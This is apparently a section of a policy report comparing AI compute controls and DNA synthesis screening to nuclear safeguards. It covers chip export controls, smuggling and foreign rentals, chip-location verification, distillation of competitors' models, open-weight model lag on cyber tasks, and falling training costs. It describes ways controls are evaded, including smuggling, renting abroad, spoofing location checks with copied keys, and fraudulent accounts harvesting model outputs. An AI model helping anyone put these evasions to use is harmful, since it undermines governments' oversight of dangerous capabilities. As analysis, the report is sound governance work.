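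Screening for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences would help, but scientists do not know what every sequence does, and defining those functions broadly would produce more false alarms. Esvelt also considers the minimum length a weakness. Monrad and colleagues report that current screening is less adequate on its own because of recent laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents. They are funding ways to screen shorter sequences, but admit that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped. The November policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow for a field where a gap can appear and be repaired within months.

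### How far DNA resembles uranium

In one respect, DNA suppliers are easier to supervise than nuclear plants. Every order arrives as text that software can examine before the material exists, so a supplier can refuse it before the customer has anything to divert. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have to account for plutonium that the operator already has.

The similarity to controls on fissile material weakens after delivery. Synthetic DNA is cheap and living cells can copy it, so a later inventory would be as uninformative as an inventory of bacteria. Dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory collections, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. DNA suppliers therefore control only one of several routes to a pathogen, whereas every nuclear weapon needs fissile material.

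The IAEA has also counted the same few materials for decades, while NIST will have to keep adding sequences to its list as biologists learn what more genes do and as AI produces new designs. A supplier will need the current list and working software every time it fills an order, and so will every new benchtop DNA synthesizer.

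## AI chips and training compute as a point of control

Like DNA suppliers, the makers of AI chips can refuse to sell to a customer. There are far fewer chipmakers, and nobody can train a leading model without their chips. Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is the input that makes AI look most like nuclear technology.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) first set out this argument in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are objects a government can count and track. They compare a single chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to enriched uranium.

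### Who makes the chips

An AI chip begins as a design, most often Nvidia's. A factory prints the design onto silicon using light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Data-centre companies install thousands of these chips together and use them or rent them out.

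| Step | Main firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No other supplier |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC had about 90% of the contract market in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three firms make nearly all of it |
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% of graphics processors for data centres in 2023 |
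| Data centres for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | A few large providers dominate |

The market shares come from Sastry and colleagues, and Nvidia's share excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China's market has changed since then. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese designers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21%.

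The supply chain for the most advanced chips is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues, while the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make these chips have one. A rival could not appear quickly, since the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But the monopoly could end, which makes it a less permanent basis for control than the physical properties of uranium. Some engineers also think chipmakers could produce advanced chips without EUV, though considerably less efficiently.

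The United States also needs its allies' help, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are home to several of the essential firms. The Dutch government has never let ASML export EUV machines to China, but the company sells older types of machine there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

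### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Fissile material also has the first three properties, but not always in the same way.

Large clusters of chips are detectable because they use a lot of electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues report that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. A site like this is probably easier to find than a modern centrifuge plant. However, chips emit no radiation, so customs officers cannot find them in a shipment with a radiation detector. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what it is computing, because servers leave no equivalent of the uranium particles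 that inspectors collect in an enrichment plant.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two people cannot use the same computing power at once, although any number of people can use the same algorithm. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a job, whereas a supplier cannot take back plutonium it has delivered. But chips, unlike plutonium, can be used remotely, so a company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia over the internet.

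Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so an honest inventory has none of the measurement error found at a reprocessing plant. Interpreting the count is harder. If a chip is like a centrifuge, the count shows how much a country could produce, not how much it has produced. The IAEA also measures the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce, but nobody can take a reliable inventory of trained models. Chip counts also become less informative as training methods improve. Chip controls therefore have more in common with the monitoring of centrifuge manufacture under Iran's 2015 agreement than with ordinary safeguards.

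### Compute thresholds

Several governments use training compute thresholds to decide which models deserve special attention. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of chips needed to reach a threshold depends on how fast the chips run and for how long.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format often used for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

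10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

These chips would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling. A developer could do the same work in a year with about 7,900 chips. Finishing in 90 days would require about 43,000 if the chips were used less efficiently, at 30% of their peak speed.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | Duties in force since August 2025 |
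| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023, most models | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 FLOP | 32 | Revoked in January 2025 |

A developer whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the label should not apply to its model, and the Commission can apply the label to a smaller model that it considers equally capable. California's law requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic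 risks. The 2023 order required companies to tell the US government about large training runs and the results of safety tests.

A threshold set in operations is simple, but it can become outdated within a couple of years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one of 10^26. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used for notable systems had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, a developer would go from GPT-4's total to the American threshold in about 14 months. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

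In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Their assumptions imply a cost of about $520 million. The lower figure matches the smaller number of operations used to train GPT-4. Either cost would exclude individuals and most universities.

The much lower threshold for biological models reflected a worry that even a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. But 32 chips fit into four servers and draw about as much power as a few shops, so satellite images would not reveal them. At this scale, a government would have to rely on the developer's honesty or on records from whoever sold or rented out the chips.

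Under all these laws, the developer counts its own computing operations. Officials can ask questions and impose fines, but no independent meter records how much compute went into a model. The thresholds determine which developers have duties, but they don't provide a way to verify the developer's count.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are meant to deny compute to particular countries. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS described its targets as advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

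At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections, such as the H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally. A year after setting this rule, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended licensing to more than 40 countries to stop resale through third parties. In December 2024, BIS claimed authority over more chipmaking equipment produced abroad and restricted high-bandwidth memory (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024).

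The Biden administration's last major step was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes, the rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and caps on the number sent to many others. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

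In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and each batch had to pass independent testing in the United States.

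The Chinese government then held up many of the sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that approved buyers pulled back after official guidance, because Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips and feared hidden vulnerabilities. US records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

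Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that stock could support 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

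Trump has also suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A delay like this can preserve a lead in a technology that keeps improving. Delaying a sale of plutonium would not reduce the risk in the same way, because the plutonium would be just as dangerous two years later.

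### Smuggled and rented chips

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In November 2025, they charged a group with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, they accused three people of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that had each made deals worth more than $100 million. The Senate bill would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, an incentive similar to the one the False Claims Act offers in biology.

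The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The US government began investigating it in 2024 and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a risk that it would divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the government has not proved its suspicions in court. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that the listing followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying. The listing came more than two years after the inquiry began, a long time in a market where chips become outdated so quickly.

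Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent the same computing power from data centres abroad, which appeared to be legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling.

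BIS published a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned customer access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to customers from about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

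At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to block a frontier training run at a single site. A customer could still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected data centres and use them for experiments or for running finished models. The same 750 chips could reach the old threshold for biological models in about four days.

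According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets monthly reporting rules. Chip sellers must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. Much of the checking therefore falls to companies that profit from the sale, as it does with synthetic DNA.

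Congress may soon tighten the controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills: one against smuggling, one to give Congress more say over chip exports, and one to make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

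### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have produced strong models despite the controls. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 as models trained on chips that complied with US rules, and concludes that limits on hardware did not reliably limit what Chinese companies could build. A US House committee says, however, that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. The two claims are partly compatible, because Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until it was restricted in October 2023.

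R1 is evidence of poor enforcement if the committee is right, or that a permitted chip was good enough if Gupta and Reddie are. Neither account shows what DeepSeek would have achieved with unlimited access to the best hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well an American policy was working.

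Chinese companies' use of rented data centres in Malaysia also suggests that the controls were having an effect, since the companies would have had less reason to rent there if they could have bought enough good chips at home. When BIS restricted rentals, shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers.

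The controls have also given China more reason to build its own supply chain. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that Beijing had become much more confident about making its own chips. TrendForce's projection fits his view, but Chinese chipmakers' market share could rise because their factories are making more good chips or because the two governments are keeping foreign ones out. Market share alone does not show how much computing power Chinese developers have.

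The controls appear to have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but not to have prevented capable models. They may also be encouraging competitors, which would shorten the time the controls remain useful. China's government has responded cautiously to the November rule. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the government extended a pause on its own restrictions on critical mineral exports and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new limits.

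### Ways to verify how chips are used

An export licence covers the sale of chips, but to enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also need to know where the chips are afterwards and what they are being used for. Researchers have proposed several ways to find this out, which are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it could show | Technical state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
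| Chip registry | Who should have which chips | Possible with serial numbers and sales records, but no international registry exists |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Physically sound, but not yet tested as a general legal requirement |
| Power and site monitoring | Where large data centres are and how much power they use | Available now for large, visible sites |
| Rental records | Who hired how many chips, and for how long | Cloud providers already hold much of the information |
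| Workload evidence | What kind of model a cluster trained | Mostly at the research stage |

A registry of AI chips would start at the factory, where very few companies would have to report. Each later owner would record selling, moving or destroying a chip, and inspectors would compare the records with the chips in a data centre. The main technical difficulty is preventing anyone from transferring a serial number to another device. The registry would also initially lack records for the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

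One kind of location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives an answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but not closer. Each chip needs a secret key that nobody can extract. Otherwise a smuggler could copy the key to a small computer in Singapore and have it answer in the chip's place.

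The US chip industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

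The Chip Security Act might not lead to chips that signal their location. The version a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose other methods, such as periodic audits. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, makes the sound objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could hide chips before a periodic audit. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits instead, as in nuclear inspections.

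Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Satellite images and electricity records can help find undeclared data centres. These methods work best for sites that use tens of megawatts, and less well if the owner puts the chips underground or inside another large industrial site, or spreads the work across many small sites. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training across widely scattered chips infeasible, but warned that this might change.

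Cloud providers can use their records to distinguish training from chatbot use without reading anyone's data. A large number of linked chips working for one customer for three months looks quite different from thousands of customers using a chatbot. But a company that owns its data centre has no outside provider to keep these records.

The most informative methods would examine the training itself. A developer could save copies of a model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code. An inspector would then repeat a random sample of short stretches of training and check that each one led from one saved copy to the next. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 59 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Tiny differences in how chips round numbers complicate the comparison, and few companies would willingly show an inspector their data and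 code.

Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the computing time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 useful operations in 90 days. If the owner could not explain 3% of those operations, the unexplained amount would be close to the European threshold of 10^25. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at the Rokkasho plutonium plant.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on devices called information barriers, which measure a warhead but reveal only whether it matches its description. Sastry and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, perhaps a chip that reports only whether a job complied with the rules. They consider existing ways of monitoring workloads too intrusive for an international agreement. They also discuss chips that could not join a large cluster without permission from several parties. This would require secure hardware, which could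 not easily be added to chips already in use.

### Millions of chips with harmless uses

The greatest weakness in the comparison with uranium is that chips have so many harmless uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that nuclear technology has clear boundaries between peaceful and military activity, while the same AI system could help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent. It overstates how clear the nuclear boundaries are by describing reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, since Japan built the Rokkasho plant to recycle fuel for power stations. Still, inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, and power stations have no use for uranium enriched to 90%. No measurement of a chip or a training run separates a safe model from a dangerous one as clearly.

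Supporters of compute controls reply that they do not want to regulate ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a government could regulate them and leave phones, laptops and games consoles alone. But most of the work inside AI data centres is harmless too. Amazon and Nvidia have estimated that 80% to 90% or more of this computing goes into running finished models, for instance to answer a chatbot's users. An inspector looking for one forbidden training run would therefore have to search through large amounts of legitimate computing.

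Gupta and Reddie raise a different objection, that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's armed forces run small models on devices about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, could help train a program to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Neither use requires a frontier data centre. Gupta and Reddie would rather assess what a system can do and how people intend to use it.

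These examples are strong evidence against using chip controls to prevent military AI in general. They are weaker evidence against using them for the most capable general-purpose models, which still require enormous clusters to train. Testing is a poor substitute for chip controls when a developer refuses to admit that a model exists, whereas counting chips might at least help inspectors decide where to look. The controls are weakest for specialised biological models, which could be dangerous and yet need only a few dozen chips.

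Sastry and colleagues accept that better chips and methods will gradually put more capabilities within reach of people not covered by compute controls. Governments may be able to influence when a dangerous capability spreads, and to whom, but not stop it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to use the delay to build defences.

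## Copied models and cheaper training

Chip controls limit who can train a leading AI model from scratch, but most users of such a model never train one. Once a company has paid for the training, others can copy the model, imitate it or repeat the training for less money. This is the strongest reason to compare AI with biotechnology, where a discovery may take years to make but costs almost nothing to share.

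Chip controls are weak against specialised biological models, which can take little computing power to train even the first time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A single Nvidia H100 chip could do this training in about three days.

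### Four routes

A capability can spread in four ways, which differ in how much computing power the recipient needs.

| Route | What the recipient needs | Large training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Skilled staff, data and chips | Yes, though less as methods improve |
| Open weights | A download and enough chips to run the model | No |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers and a weaker model to train on them | Some, but far less than the stronger model took |
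| Theft of weights | A way past the developer's security, and enough chips to run the model | No |

Chip controls work best against the spread of published methods, because the recipient still needs chips to do the training. Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

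Open release and theft both give the recipient a finished model. Anyone can download an open model, but a thief may keep the stolen copy private, so theft mainly benefits rival governments, competitors and well-organised criminal or terrorist groups. RAND found that nobody can yet protect weights from the most capable governments, so a country short of chips might still steal a model it could not have trained. It would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used for training.

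Distillation, which trains a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers, can save a great deal of compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation is legal and common, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account might not look unusual for a business customer.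 Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents on the practice. In a 2024 case described in The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can reuse such examples indefinitely, so they pay for each expensive answer only once.

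Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs. A company that only distils will therefore tend to stay behind the model it copies, but its own model could still be dangerous if the original is.

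### How far open models lag behind

The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, still outperform the best open-weight models. Researchers measure the lag as the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
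| UK AI Security Institute, tests in 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates come from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In May 2026, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may make open models look closer than they are.

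In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically trained novice could do to ones that require deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did as well on these as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did as well as one released five months before it.

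AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when released, so V4-Pro's lag on long tasks was greater than the headline range. No one was defending the simulated network, and AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance.

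Other comparisons suggest the real gap is wider. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models.

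The lag has also varied. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months. The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the new US rule on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation were taking effect. If so, governments and companies can at least slow some of the routes. But this forecast came within weeks of the rule, too early to show a lasting change.

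Open models are also often much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Cheaper training

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls as chips provide more computing power per dollar and more efficient algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Pilz and colleagues cite an image-recognition program that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

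Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves in language models. An influential 2024 study led by Ho found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other similar estimates, including a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and left out later stages that have since become important.

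Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6 times a year. They assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the differences in their scores come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

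e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

Because k is in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. The three Llama families gave yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, because the training compute for those models does not include the compute used to train the teacher model.

The highest of these estimates concern catch-up, or how quickly later developers can reach a capability level that someone else has already reached. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the model that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The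 median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

Catch-up matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities because it includes the shortcuts that imitators use. It is also harder to measure, because each trend is based on a handful of models and developers may train later models specifically to do well on the tests. Ho notes that the same method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. MIRI's author expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess, for all stages of training, is 10 times, with a range from 2 to 50.

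Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress comes from methods that work best at large scale, a developer with a few dozen chips will miss part of it. Better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the rest, probably helps small developers more.

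### A threshold that shrinks

Suppose a dangerous capability today needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. The table shows what would happen if efficiency kept improving at each of the estimated rates.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed for 90 days | Time until it falls below the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 25 months |
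| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | 8 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for about two weeks | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe, and nobody has good evidence that such rapid gains could continue for three years, but the argument also holds at slower rates. Unlike the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium, the number of chips needed for a training run would still fall quickly. With a sixfold gain each year, a run that now takes 32,000 chips would take about 150 after three years, far fewer than the roughly 750 that a Chinese company can still rent at one foreign site without the provider needing a US licence.

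Models with similar capabilities already fall on opposite sides of the European training-compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index after about 5.8 × 10^24 training operations, which is below the threshold. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released six months earlier, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5 and 50 times the threshold.

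Comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5 exaggerates the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher than either model with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, among other companies, of distillation, so the figure for Kimi K2.5 may leave out compute that somebody else paid for. Even so, a law based only on training compute would treat these two equally capable models very differently, and would place the heavier duties on Grok 4, which is not available to download.

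Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would have to divide the threshold by 216 within three years, and the law would then apply to many universities and small companies. They could instead leave the threshold near the frontier, where the law would cover the developers most likely to produce new dangers but not those who reproduce existing ones.

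### Why the largest developers still matter

Pilz and colleagues give the main argument for watching the frontier anyway. Greater efficiency has two effects, which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first described for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that invest most, gets better performance for the same investment.

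For example, suppose one company trains with 10^26 operations and another with a thousandth of that, and both become 6 times as efficient each year. The smaller company needs about 3.9 years to reach the larger one's present level. By then, the larger company can train a model that would have needed 10^29 operations with today's methods, so it is still a thousand times ahead. If efficiency instead triples each year, the smaller company takes 6.3 years to reach the larger one's present level.

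The largest companies have also increased their spending and kept their best methods secret, which widens their lead. They are likely to encounter each new danger first, so a government can require them to test for it and report what they find. Governments have had no such regular warning of nuclear dangers. A government that buys a few hundred chips three years from now will probably be repeating what a large AI company has already done and could have reported.

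The delay is shorter than in this simple account when developers copy, distill or steal models instead of training their own. This explains how an open model can be four months behind when the smaller company in the example was years behind. A developer may also release a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability.

A lead is also less useful once a capability is good enough to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues point out that a field can have a performance ceiling, beyond which improvement makes little practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which small developers could catch up with the leaders. A model that can help someone make a dangerous toxin is still unsafe if a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find a cure for a toxin designed with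 a weaker one.

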